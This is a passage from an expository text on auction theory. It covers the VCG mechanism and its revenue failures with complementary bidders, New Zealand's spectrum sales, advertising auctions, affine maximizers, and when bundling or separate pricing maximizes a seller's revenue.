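Bidders therefore have no reason to spend money on finding out what their rivals will do, and the items go where they are worth most. Ausubel and Milgrom also report that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism with these two properties in which losing bidders pay nothing. Allowing BIC mechanisms doesn't help the seller either. If bidders' values are independent and vary continuously from zero upwards, every such mechanism that always allocates efficiently and charges losers nothing earns the same on average as VCG. This is because, as in Myerson's payment formula, truthfulness determines the payments once the seller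 has fixed who gets what. Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry proved in 1997 that no efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism earns more than VCG. A seller who wants more revenue has to use a mechanism that sometimes gives items to the wrong bidder or leaves them unsold.

### Additive bidders

If the bidders are additive, the total value of an allocation is a sum over the items, so the seller maximizes it by giving each item to the bidder who reports the highest value for it. Without a given winner, each of his items would have gone to the next-highest bidder, so he pays the second-highest bid on each item he wins. VCG is therefore equivalent to a separate second-price auction for each item, with no reserve prices.

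VCG's revenue follows from the single-item results. With two items and two bidders whose values are all uniform between 0 and 1, VCG earns 2/3 on average, and item-wise Myerson earns 5/6. With ten such bidders, the difference shrinks to about a hundredth of one percent. With one bidder, nobody else suffers a loss, so under VCG he takes both items and pays nothing. A posted price of 1/2 for each item would earn a total of 1/2 on average.

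VCG's revenue depends on the number of serious bidders for each item, not the total number of bidders. If Ann wants only the first item and Ben only the second, VCG earns nothing from them. But an extra additive bidder can never reduce revenue, because he cannot lower the second-highest bid on any item. Sellers can combine VCG with entry fees, which recover some of the revenue it leaves with the bidders.

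### Revenue that falls as bidders enter

The analysis changes if some bidders care about combinations of items. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a government selling two radio licences, A and B. Bidder 1 values the pair at $2 billion but has no use for a single licence. Bidder 2 values A at $2 billion, bidder 3 values B at $2 billion, and neither has any use for a second licence.

The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total value of 4. Without bidder 2, the others could get a total value of 2, either with bidder 1 receiving both licences or with bidder 3 receiving B. With bidder 2 present, they still get 2, because bidder 3 receives B. Bidder 2 therefore causes the others no loss and pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3, so the government receives nothing for two licences worth $4 billion.

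Without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 would have tied and the winner would have paid 2. The next table varies bidder 3's value for B and keeps everything else the same.

| Bidder 3's value for B ($bn) | Total value of the allocation ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

Every dollar that bidder 3 adds to the total value reduces the seller's revenue by a dollar. Bidders 2 and 3 have to outbid bidder 1 together, so the more one of them bids, the less the other has to pay. Once each bids enough to beat bidder 1 without the other's help, neither pays anything.

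Ausubel and Milgrom judge whether revenue is too low by comparing it with what the seller could get by making a deal with some of the bidders and excluding the rest. In the licence example, bidder 1 would offer her something for both licences, and she would receive at least 2 in any outcome that left the two of them no reason to make such a deal. The core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by trading among themselves. The paper proves that whenever the VCG outcome lies outside the core, the seller earns less than in every outcome inside it. In the example, she could also have sold the two licences as a single package. Each of the three bidders would have paid up to 2 for it, so an ordinary ascending auction would have raised about 2.

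### Colluding losers and false names

Bidders can produce the zero-revenue outcome on purpose. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value their licences at only 0.5 each. If everyone bids truthfully, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays 1. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, they win, pay nothing and gain 0.5 each. In a single-item second-price auction, losers cannot profit by raising their bids together, because whichever of them won would pay more than the item is worth to him.

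This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers a bidder who acts alone. If bidder 2 bids 2 and bidder 3 bids his true 0.5, they still win, but bidder 2 pays 1.5 for a licence worth 0.5 to him. Bidder 3 gets his licence free whether or not he keeps the agreement. The scheme needs some trust, because each partner would lose a lot if the other bid honestly.

A bidder who uses two names doesn't have that problem. Suppose a company values one licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1. If it bids honestly, it loses to bidder 1. But if the government cannot check identities, the company can register as two bidders, bid 2 for A under one name and 2 for B under the other, and win both licences for nothing. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, who first studied the problem around 2000, call this false-name bidding. It is a particular danger in online auctions, where opening another account may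 cost very little.

VCG can also discourage useful mergers. In the earlier case, bidders 2 and 3 value their licences at 2 each and pay nothing. If they merged before the auction, the merged firm would have to pay 2, which is what the licences are worth to bidder 1. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the licences' combined value by at least 2, so they would turn down a merger that raised it by only 1.

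### How special the bad cases are

All these examples depend on bidder 1 having no use for one licence without the other. If he valued each licence at 1, whether or not he got the other, bidders 2 and 3 would pay 1 each and the government would earn 2. False names and collusion among losers would no longer be profitable.

Ausubel and Milgrom generalise this. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes him want less of another. If items are substitutes for every bidder, VCG outcomes are always in the core, an extra bidder never reduces revenue, and neither losing bidders nor a bidder with several names can gain by the tricks above. When a new bidder takes some items, fewer are left for the others. If the items are substitutes, this raises the marginal value of each remaining item, so the others pay more for what they win. The opposite happened in the licence example,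 because once bidder 3 had taken B, A was worthless to bidder 1, so bidder 2 had no competition for it.

Additive bidders satisfy the condition, since the price of one item does not affect their demand for another. Most multi-item auction theory assumes additive bidders, so the dramatic failures do not arise there, and the objection to VCG is that it has no reserve prices. Bidders can still collude, however. If the three highest bids for an item are 10, 8 and 3, the second-highest bidder can stay away in return for a share of the 5 that the winner saves.

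Conversely, if even one bidder may have values that violate the condition, and the others may have any additive values, then each of the failures occurs for some combination of values. Package bids are most useful when items are worth more together, which is also when a seller cannot rule out very low revenue. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that VCG is "a lovely and elegant reference point" but an unlikely design for a real auction. That judgment seems right for spectrum licences with strong complementarities, but too sweeping for sales in which each bidder wants one item or the value of an item depends little on which others the bidder wins.

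When bidders have limited budgets, truthful bidding may not be their best strategy, even if nobody values the items more together than separately. Suppose, with all amounts in billions of dollars, that Ann values each of two licences at 1 but can bid at most 1.2 in total. Ben wants one licence and bids 0.8. Carl also wants one, and will bid either 1.1 or nothing. If Carl bids nothing, Ann does best to win both licences, which she can do only by bidding less than 0.4 for a single licence, since she can bid at most 1.2 for the pair. If Carl bids 1.1, she can win only one licence, and must bid more than 0.8 for it. Her best bid therefore depends on Carl's, although she would pay only 0.8 in either case, which is well within her budget.

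### Finding the best allocation

For additive bidders, the seller only has to find the highest bid on each item. When bidders have values for packages, the work grows quickly with the number of items. Twenty items can form more than a million packages, and a bidder might value each one differently. Finding the best way to divide the items is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. To calculate the payments, the seller has to solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out.

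The seller cannot safely replace the best allocation with a good approximation. Suppose she saves time by accepting the largest bid first. Bidder 1 bids his true value of 3 for a pair of licences, and bidders 2 and 3 bid 2 each for one licence. Bidder 1 wins, although the licences are worth 4 in total to the other two. The VCG formula charges him 4, so he loses 1 and would do better to bid less than 2. The proof of truthfulness requires the seller to choose the allocation with the highest total value, which accepting the largest bid first does not guarantee.

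The VCG mechanism is rarely used, and its complexity is only part of the reason. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that buyers have used other kinds of package auction for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London, so small package auctions are practical.

### New Zealand's spectrum sales

New Zealand's government began selling rights to radio frequencies in 1990. On the advice of consultants, it ran a separate sealed-bid second-price auction for each licence, which is equivalent to VCG if bidders are additive. In the best-known cases, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000 (Milgrom, *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, 2004). Total revenue was about NZ$36 million, compared with the NZ$250 million the consultants had predicted.

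According to the official results in Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, BellSouth paid NZ$25.2 million for a nationwide cellular band, while a Telecom company won the neighbouring band, of almost the same width, for NZ$5,000. The government had to offer the second band again in 1993 after a court case.

We would expect prices like these from second-price auctions with very few bidders and no meaningful reserve. With the same bids, a reserve of NZ$1 million would have raised the NZ$5,000 price to NZ$1 million. The bidders' values also weren't additive, which caused a different problem. Seven of the licences were for nearly identical television channels, and a firm that wanted one or two had to guess which to bid on. The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 on each of six and won one, for NZ$100,000. Another firm, BCL, bid about NZ$255,000 on a single licence and paid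 NZ$200,000. A full VCG mechanism would have let both firms state how much they would pay for any one channel. Milgrom therefore blames the separate auctions more than the pricing rule.

The government switched to first-price auctions. As Milgrom notes, this did not guarantee higher prices, but it stopped the public from seeing how much more the winners had been willing to pay. By 1996 the government had moved to auctions that offer all licences at once over several rounds, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

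How much money New Zealand lost is less clear than the anecdotes suggest. After adjusting for population differences, Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's cellular prices were very similar to those in later American auctions, which used rising bids over many rounds. The prediction of NZ$250 million may have been too high. But average prices can conceal large differences between bands, such as one band selling for five thousand times as much as its neighbour.

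### Advertising auctions

Online advertising suits VCG better, because an advertiser usually wants one position on a page and regards the positions as substitutes. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook used VCG to sell advertisements, and describe how Google, their employer, came to use something close to it.

Suppose a page has two positions, which attract 100 and 60 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at $5, $3 and $1. The $5 advertiser gets the top position. Without him, the $3 advertiser would move up and gain 40 clicks, worth $120, and the $1 advertiser would gain 60 clicks, worth $60. He pays the sum, $180. The $3 advertiser gets the second position and pays $60, because without him the $1 advertiser would gain those 60 clicks.

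Google's search auction instead charges each advertiser the next-highest bid per click. If everyone bid their values, it would collect $300 for the top position. But the $5 advertiser would gain $200 there, and $240 if he bid low enough to take the lower position at $1 a click. Bidding one's value is therefore not an equilibrium, and advertisers bid less. In the equilibrium with the lowest revenue, Google earns the same $240 in total as it would under VCG. A seller who assumes that bids would stay the same under both rules may wrongly think VCG would earn her less.

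Eric Veach, an engineer at Google, devised a truthful version of its ad auction in 2002, but the company decided against switching. Its engineers were busy with the existing auction, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. Ten years later, Google adopted a near-VCG auction for advertisements that it matches to the text of a page. It now wanted to vary the layout, for example by showing one large advertisement instead of four small ones. VCG can price any layout, and advertisers could keep the same bid for all of them. Varian and Harris write that the system seems to work well, but they give no revenue figures.

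### Affine maximizers

A seller can give up some efficiency for revenue and still keep truthful bidding dominant. In an affine maximizer, she fixes a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a bonus λ(a) for each allocation before anyone bids. She then picks the allocation c that maximizes the weighted total plus the bonus,

Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ(a) + λ(a),

where bᵢ(a) is the value that bidder i reports. Let Wᵢ(a) be the same sum without bidder i's own term. He pays

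pᵢ = [maxₐ Wᵢ(a) − Wᵢ(c)] / wᵢ.

With all weights equal to 1 and no bonuses, this auction is VCG. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, a 2022 paper on tuning such auctions, gives the same formulas. The proof that VCG is truthful also applies with other weights and bonuses. A bidder's gain multiplied by wᵢ equals the sum that the seller maximizes, calculated with the bidder's true value, minus a term that the bidder cannot influence.

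A bonus for keeping an item works as a reserve price. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome "unsold" gets a bonus of 1/2. The seller now sells only if the buyer's value is at least 1/2, and the buyer pays 1/2. Expected revenue rises from zero under VCG to 1/4, the most the seller can earn.

Bonuses can also handicap a strong bidder. In the earlier example of Myerson's auction, one bidder's value was uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. The seller can reproduce that auction with a bonus of 0.5 if the weaker bidder wins and 1 if nobody does. At values of 0.8 and 1.2, the weaker bidder's total is 1.3, so he wins. The best total without him is 1.2, so he pays 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, as before. This works because both virtual values rise in a straight line with the bidder's value. When the bidders' distributions differ and their virtual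 values are curved, weights and bonuses can usually only approximate Myerson's auction.

In the licence example, a bonus can make up for the lack of competition against bidders 2 and 3. Suppose the seller adds a bonus of 1.5 to the allocation in which bidder 1 gets both licences.

| Bonus ($bn) | Winners | Total value ($bn) | Revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
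| 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

With a bonus of 1.5, bidder 1's total is 3.5, still less than the 4 from bidders 2 and 3. These two still win, but each now pays 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so revenue rises from 0 to 3 with no loss of efficiency. If the bonus is 2.5, bidder 1 wins licences that are worth twice as much to the others, and revenue falls to 1.5. The seller has to choose the bonus before she sees the bids, because a bidder might gain by lying if the bids affected it. She therefore needs to know something about the distribution after all.

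*Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (2016) describes several restricted families of affine maximizers that are easier to tune. One of these, the mixed bundling auction, gives bonuses only to allocations in which one bidder receives everything. *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information* (2023) notes that affine maximizers can earn much more than plain VCG.

A seller who considers only affine maximizers may miss the best truthful auction. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every DSIC mechanism chooses its outcomes as an affine maximizer does if at least three outcomes are possible and people may value them in any way (*Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, 2024, restates the theorem). Auctions don't meet the last condition, because a bidder normally cares only about what he receives. *Characterizing Optimal Adword Auctions* proves that in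 auctions for advertising positions, some truthful and individually rational mechanisms are not affine maximizers.

Good parameters are also hard to find. Three bidders and ten items allow more than a million allocations, counting those in which some items stay unsold, and each could have its own bonus. Researchers often limit the search to a short list of allocations, which may include lotteries, and adjust the list along with the weights and bonuses. As *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* explains, every choice of these parameters gives a DSIC and individually rational auction, so researchers can choose them for revenue alone. This makes affine maximizers convenient for neural networks, because bad training reduces the seller's revenue but never gives a bidder a reason to lie.

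## Selling several items to one buyer, separately or as one bundle

With a single buyer, the VCG mechanism gives every item away, so a seller who wants revenue has to set prices. If there is also only one item, Myerson's auction posts the price that maximizes expected revenue. There are two simple ways to extend this to several items. In item-wise Myerson, the seller posts the best price for each item, and the buyer takes the ones he wants. SRev is the expected revenue from these prices. In bundled Myerson, the seller posts the best price for all the items as a single package. The buyer values the package at the sum of his values for the items, and BRev is the expected revenue from selling it at this price.

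Even in very simple cases where a buyer is additive and his values for two items are independent, the best selling method can earn more than selling the items separately. Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, note that one would expect it to earn exactly the sum of what each item earns alone.

### Two items worth between 0 and 1

Suppose the buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As before, the best separate price is 1/2 for each item, so SRev is 1/2.

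The buyer's two values are the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The buyer refuses a bundle price of p if the values total less than p. The points where this happens form a triangle in one corner, with area p²/2 if p is at most 1, so the expected revenue is p(1 − p²/2). Its derivative, 1 − 3p²/2, is zero at p = √(2/3), or about 0.816. The buyer accepts this price with probability 2/3, so BRev is about 0.544, 9% more than SRev.

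| | Separate prices | One bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.500 | 0.544 |
| Value lost because items stay unsold | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| Gain the buyer keeps | 0.250 | 0.274 |

Each column adds up to 1, the average value of the two items together. The bundle sells 4/3 items on average instead of 1, so less value is lost, and here the seller and the average buyer both gain. Some buyers still do worse. A buyer with values 0.8 and 0 would gain 0.3 from buying the first item at 1/2, but he refuses the bundle. A buyer who values each item at 0.45 does better, because he buys nothing at separate prices but takes the bundle.

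### Why a discount on the pair raises revenue

A seller who charges 1/2 for each item can also earn more by keeping those prices and offering both items together for 1 − δ, a small discount.

A quarter of buyers would have bought both items anyway, and they now pay δ less, which costs the seller δ/4. But a buyer who would have bought only the first item can now add the second for 1/2 − δ, and does so if he values it at between 1/2 − δ and 1/2. The probability of such a buyer is δ/2, and a buyer who would have bought only the second item is equally likely to add the first. Together these buyers have probability δ and each pays about 1/2 more than before, so they bring in about δ/2, twice what the seller loses from the discount.

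With a discount of 0.1, for example, the seller loses 0.025 on buyers who would have bought both items anyway and earns an extra 0.04 from buyers who add a second item. She also earns 0.0045 from buyers who value each item at slightly less than 1/2 and would otherwise have bought neither. Revenue rises from 0.5 to 0.5195.

The factor of two is not special to uniform values. Let p₁ and p₂ be the best separate prices for two independent items, with distributions F₁ and F₂ and densities f₁ and f₂. The discount costs

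δ × (1 − F₁(p₁)) × (1 − F₂(p₂)).

The buyers of the first item who add the second bring in

δ × (1 − F₁(p₁)) × f₂(p₂) × p₂.

Because p₂ is the best price for the second item, a small change in it has no effect on revenue, so p₂f₂(p₂) = 1 − F₂(p₂). The extra revenue from buyers of the first item who add the second therefore covers the whole discount. By the same argument, the extra revenue from buyers of the second item who add the first covers it a second time, because the single discount acts as a price cut on both items.

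R. Preston McAfee, John McMillan and Michael Whinston proved in 1989 that, under certain continuity conditions, such a discount always beats separate prices for two independent items. *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021), a paper on sellers who do not know what a buyer has learned, says that separate sale is never optimal when values are independent. This summary omits the continuity conditions, without which the result can fail. Hart and Nisan give the example of two items that are each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. No buyer values an item at slightly less than 1, so a small discount attracts nobody. Separate prices bring in a total expected revenue of 1, compared with 3/4 for the best bundle price.

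The argument shows that separate prices are not optimal, but adding only a discount for buying both items may raise revenue just modestly. If the buyer's value for each item is uniform and each still costs 1/2 alone, the best discount on the pair is about 0.19, and revenue is 0.526. Selling only the bundle earns 0.544. A seller who offers the bundle along with single items at prices above 1/2 earns slightly more than with either of these schemes.

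### Bundling as averaging

Bundling can earn a seller more even when the goods are unrelated, an observation that *Optimal Automated Market Makers* (2024) credits to a 1976 paper by William Adams and Janet Yellen. A seller loses revenue because she doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. If she sells 100 items together, she only has to predict his total value, which is easier because high values for some items tend to offset low values for others.

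If a buyer's values for m items are independent and uniform on [0, 1], their total has mean m/2 and standard deviation √(m/12). The average value per item has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√m, which is 0.29 for one item and 0.029 for a hundred. With many items, the seller can therefore price the bundle slightly below the mean total and expect the buyer to accept almost always.

| Items | Best bundle price per item | Buyers who accept | Revenue per item |
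|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 67% | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 74% | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.393 | 88% | 0.345 |
| 100 | 0.445 | 97% | 0.432 |
| 1,000 | 0.477 | 99% | 0.474 |

Selling separately earns 0.25 per item, regardless of the number of items. As that number grows, the bundle's revenue per item approaches 0.5, the average value of an item, which is the most a seller can earn from buyers who can refuse to buy. The bundle's best price per item falls at first, because the seller gains more from selling to more people, and rises again once a buyer's total value for the bundle becomes predictable.

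The table also shows that the bundle can earn much less than the limit. With ten items, it earns only 69% of the average total value. *Bounding the Optimal Revenue of Selling Multiple Goods* (Giannakopoulos, 2015) gives a tighter limit by proving that no mechanism earns more than m(1 + m²)/(2(1 + m)²) from m uniform items. For two items this is 0.556, so the bundle earns at least 98% of the optimum.

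Hart and Nisan credit the general result to two 1999 papers, one by Mark Armstrong and the other by Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson. It holds for any distribution, provided that the items' values are independent and have the same distribution, and that this distribution stays fixed as the number of items grows. The result can fail without the last condition. Suppose there are a great many items, each worth 1 to the buyer with a small probability and 0 otherwise, so that he wants 2.655 of them on average. His total value then varies widely, and is often 1 and often 5, however many items are on sale. Selling the items separately earns 2.655 on average, while the best bundle price earns about 1.48, or 55.9% as much. Kupfer (2018), in *A Note on the Ratio of Revenues Between Selling in a Bundle and Separately*, proves that for independent items with the same distribution, the best bundle price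 always earns at least this fraction of the revenue from selling separately.

Averaging also depends on how values are correlated. If a buyer with a uniform value for one item always has the same value for the other, the values don't average out, and the bundle is like one item worth twice as much. Its best price is 1, which earns 0.5, the same as separate prices. But if the second value is always 1 minus the first, every buyer values the pair at 1, so the seller can charge 1 and earn 1, twice as much as from separate prices. The more closely the buyer's values move together, the less the seller tends to gain from bundling.

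### When a bundle earns much less

A bundle has only one price, which is a problem if the items would sell best at very different prices. Suppose the first item is worth 100 with probability 1/100, the second is worth 10,000 with probability 1/10,000, and the third is worth 1,000,000 with probability 1/1,000,000. Otherwise each is worth nothing.

If the seller prices the items separately at 100, 10,000 and a million, she earns an average of 1 from each, or 3 in total. If she sells all three as a bundle for 100, a buyer who wants any of them will accept, but she earns only 100 from the rare buyer who would have paid a million. Her average revenue is 100 × (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001), or about 1.01. If she charges 10,000 for the bundle, she loses everyone who wants only the first item, and again earns about 1.01. At a price of a million, she earns 1.

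Hart and Nisan state the example for any number of items. Item j is worth Mʲ with probability 1/Mʲ, where M is a large number, and nothing otherwise. Selling m items separately earns m, while selling them as a bundle earns at most 1 + 1/(M − 1). Averaging across items does not help the bundle, because the total value is almost always zero and, when it isn't, almost always comes from a single item.

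Production costs are another reason not to sell only a bundle. So far the items have cost the seller nothing. If each costs c to produce, a buyer of the bundle may receive an item that he values at less than c. Suppose the two uniform items cost 0.5 each. Separate prices of 0.75 give the seller an expected profit of 0.125, while the best bundle price, 4/3, gives her 0.074. For these items, separate sale is more profitable once c exceeds about 0.14. Pure bundles are therefore more attractive for software or recorded music, where another copy costs almost nothing, than for furniture.

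The discount argument still holds if the second item costs c to produce. An extra sale of it then earns p₂ − c instead of p₂, but the best separate price satisfies (p₂ − c)f₂(p₂) = 1 − F₂(p₂), so the gains from a small discount are still twice the loss. A furniture shop may therefore profit from a discount on a table and chairs bought together, even if it would earn less by refusing to sell the table alone.

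### When separate prices earn much less

Selling items separately does worst when a few buyers have extremely high values. Suppose each item is worth at least t with probability 1/t, for every t of 1 or more. At a price of 1 everyone buys, at 10 a tenth of buyers do, and at 1,000 a thousandth do, so the seller earns an average of 1 per buyer at any price of 1 or more. The average value of each item is infinite, but the seller can get an average of only 1 per item by selling separately.

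With two such items, selling them separately earns 2. Selling them as a bundle at price p earns 2 + 2 ln(p − 1)/p, which is largest when p is about 4.59. About 56% of buyers accept that price, and revenue is about 2.56, 28% more than from selling separately. Hart and Nisan prove that no mechanism earns more from the two items.

With m items, the bundle's revenue is of the order of m ln m, compared with m for separate sale, so its advantage grows without limit. The logarithm comes from capping each value at m ln m, which gives it a finite average of 1 + ln(m ln m). The total of m capped values therefore averages more than m ln m, and when m is large it is usually fairly close to its average. The real total is at least as high as the capped one, so if the seller charges half of m ln m for the bundle, the buyer accepts with probability above one half, and expected revenue is at least (m ln m)/4.

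The advantage grows slowly, since ln m is only about 7 for a thousand items. By contrast, the bundle's disadvantage relative to separate sale in the earlier example grows in proportion to the number of items.

### When one bundle is exactly optimal

For two items with uniformly distributed values, pure bundling is nearly, but not exactly, optimal. Suppose the bundle costs t, and the seller also offers the second item alone for t − ε. Only buyers who value the first item at less than ε will prefer this offer to the bundle. Those among them who value the second item at more than t would have bought the bundle and now pay ε less, so the seller loses about ε²(1 − t). The offer also attracts new buyers, whose total value for the two items is just below t. Their values form a small triangle with area ε²/2, and each pays about t, so they bring in about ε²t/2. The gain exceeds the loss if t is greater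 than 2/3.

The best bundle price, 0.816, is above 2/3, so the seller should also offer the items separately. If she sells either one alone for 0.716 and leaves the bundle price unchanged, her revenue rises from 0.544 to 0.547. Chen and Gui generalize this test to two items with any symmetric distribution on the square that meets a regularity condition. They calculate the threshold that replaces 2/3 from the distribution and prove that pure bundling can be optimal only if the best bundle price does not exceed it. This condition is also sufficient if the threshold meets a further condition for buyers with higher values for the first item.

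Two items with independent exponential values averaging 1 pass the test. Each value exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 2. The best bundle price is about 1.618, which is below the threshold, so also offering one item alone for slightly less than the bundle would reduce revenue. The bundle earns 0.840 on average, compared with 0.736 from separate prices. Giannakopoulos proves that the bundle is optimal among all mechanisms for any number of independent items with the same exponential distribution.

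A minimum value for each item also favours bundling. If both values are uniform between c and c + 1, a buyer will choose a single item over the bundle only if it is at least c cheaper. The seller therefore loses at least c on each buyer who switches from the bundle to a single item. Gregory Pavlov showed that pure bundling is optimal for two such items once c reaches about 0.077. At c = 1, the seller earns 2.21 on average from the bundle and 2 from separate prices.

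*Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2014) gives an exact test of whether selling only the bundle is optimal, for any number of items and most smooth distributions. A menu determines how much each type of buyer gains, and these gains determine revenue. For each type, the test uses the change in revenue when that type's gain rises slightly. Truthfulness limits how gains can differ between types. The bundle is optimal exactly when no permitted change in gains would raise revenue, either among the buyers who refuse the bundle or among those who accept it. Earlier work, including a 2006 paper by Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent, had found conditions that guarantee optimality, but the bundle could also be optimal for distributions that fail them.

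Nima Haghpanah and Jason Hartline found another condition, which does not require additive values. In the version in *Screening Frontiers* (2026), buyers differ along a single scale, and pure bundling is optimal if the value of every smaller bundle, as a share of the value of the whole, never falls as one moves up the scale. A small bundle offered to buyers at the bottom would then appeal even more strongly to those at the top, who would otherwise have paid for everything. This version is of little use for additive buyers, because their shares for two items add up to 1 and the condition therefore holds only if both shares stay constant. *A Characterization for Optimal Bundling of Products with Non-Additive Values* (2021) notes that Haghpanah and Hartline also have a weaker, probabilistic condition for buyers who differ in several ways.

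Correlation can also make the bundle optimal. *Optimally Selling Heterogeneous Objects by Quantity* (Chen, 2026) describes two goods for a specialized interest, each worth between 0 and 1. Buyers with little interest tend to value both goods modestly and about equally, while enthusiasts value them more highly in total but tend to prefer one more strongly. For one such distribution, the optimal menu offers only the pair, at a price of 1, and earns 0.667, compared with about 0.543 from the best separate prices.

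### Many uniform items

Two results about bundles of many uniform items seem to conflict. By the averaging argument, the share of the optimal revenue that the bundle earns approaches 100% as the number of items grows. But Daskalakis and colleagues prove that if values are uniform between c and c + 1, pure bundling is not optimal for any sufficiently large number of items n. Their proof applies whenever

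(n + 1)/n! + nc/(n − 1)! < 1.

For c = 0, this holds for three or more items, and the test with single items already rules out the bundle as optimal for two. For c = 1, the bundle is exactly optimal with two items but not with four or more.

Both results can hold because a nearly optimal mechanism can still be improved slightly. With 100 items, each worth between 0 and 1, the best bundle price is about 44.5, and about 3% of buyers refuse it. Some of them value the first item at almost 1. Suppose the seller also offers that item alone for 1 − ε. Of the buyers who value it at more than that, nearly 2% would have refused the bundle, so she gains an amount proportional to ε. She loses money only on buyers who would have accepted the bundle but now prefer the single item. Such a buyer must value the item at more than 1 − ε and gain less than ε from the bundle, and the probability of meeting both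 conditions is proportional to ε². The offer therefore raises revenue if ε is small enough. But as the number of items grows, fewer buyers refuse the bundle, so the seller has less to gain from offering them something else.

The argument works only if there is a highest possible value. Exponential values have no maximum, so the argument does not contradict the result that the bundle is optimal for any number of exponential items. If the seller offers one exponential item alone at a high price, bundle buyers who value it far above that price may also switch to buying it alone, and their number does not shrink to zero as it does when values have a maximum.

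Daskalakis and colleagues show that the bundle is exactly optimal for any fixed number of items if c is large enough, but that for any fixed c it stops being optimal once there are enough items.

### When separate prices are exactly optimal

When values are independent, separate sale can be optimal only if the discount argument fails, which requires gaps between the values a buyer may have. Suppose two items are each worth 1 or H with equal probability, where H is at least 2, and the seller charges H for each. To sell a second item to a buyer who values it at 1, she has to cut the price of the pair from 2H to H + 1. She then loses H − 1 on each buyer who values both items at H, and gains 1 on each buyer who values exactly one at H. The first group is a quarter of buyers and the second is half, so the cut raises revenue only if H is less than 3. At H = 2, separate prices earn 2 per buyer on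 average and the bundle earns 2.25, but at H = 4 separate prices earn 4 and the bundle earns 3.75.

*Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (Mikami, 2026) shows that for independent items with regular distributions and finitely many possible values, pricing each item separately at its highest possible value is optimal if the second-highest values are low enough or rare enough. This condition gets stricter as items are added. For example, with m items each worth 1 or H with equal probability, H has to be at least m + 1. If each item is worth either nothing or a fixed amount, as in the example with 100, 10,000 and a million, selling separately is always optimal.

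Separate prices can also be optimal for values that vary continuously, if they are correlated. Chen takes two independent exponential values with an average of 1 and keeps only the buyers whose two values differ by at most 1/2. The optimal menu charges 1/2 for one item and 1 for both, with no discount. It earns 0.487, while the best bundle price earns 0.467. The two values are always close together, so bundling averages out little of their variation.

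*When is Separate Sales Optimal?* (Kwak, 2026) studies the extreme case where, if one buyer values a good more than another does, the first also values every other good more. Separate prices are then optimal for every distribution of buyers if and only if the rate at which buyers would trade any one good for another moves in only one direction as their values rise.

Separate prices have a different advantage if the seller doesn't know how the values are correlated. Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, considers a seller who knows the distribution of each item's value but nothing about how the values depend on each other. The seller judges each mechanism by its expected revenue under the worst possible dependence. Carroll proves that selling each item separately maximizes this worst-case revenue.

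When a buyer's values for two items are each uniform between 0 and 1, separate prices of 1/2 earn 0.5 whatever the correlation, because the revenue from each item depends only on its own distribution. Revenue from the bundle at 0.816 does depend on the correlation. Suppose that buyers who value the first item at less than about 0.816 value the two together at just under 0.816, and that all other buyers value the two items equally. Each value is still uniform between 0 and 1, but only about 18% of buyers now accept the bundle, and revenue falls to 0.15. With a bundle, the seller can guarantee at most 0.25, by charging 1/2.

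This is a strong argument for separate prices if the seller has no data on which items the same people buy. It is weaker if she has sales records, because she could detect the worst case's pairing of high and low values. *Multi-Dimensional Screening* finds that pure bundling can become optimal under another kind of uncertainty, when the seller does not know how much the buyer has learned about his own values before he buys, even if it would not be optimal for a buyer who knew them exactly.

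## The best possible multi-item mechanism and why Myerson's method does not reach it

For one buyer and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, the best separate prices earn 0.5 on average, the best bundle price earns 0.544, and the best possible mechanism earns about 0.549. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent published the optimal menu in 2006, 25 years after Myerson's paper. It took so long because one step in Myerson's derivation works only for a single item.

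### Where Myerson's argument stops

With one item, a buyer's type is a single number, the buyer's value for the item. The seller can choose the chance of winning separately for each value, provided the chance never falls as the value rises. The gain of a buyer with value v is then the integral of these chances from 0 to v.

With two items, a type is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square. A truthful buyer gets his favourite menu entry, and his gain from any one entry, q·x − s, is a linear function of his values. His gain u(x) is therefore the maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex. Its slope in the direction of each item is his chance of getting that item. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that the converse also holds, so a mechanism is truthful exactly when each bidder's gain is a convex function of his values and its slopes are his allocation probabilities (as restated in Giannakopoulos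 and Koutsoupias, 2018, *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*).

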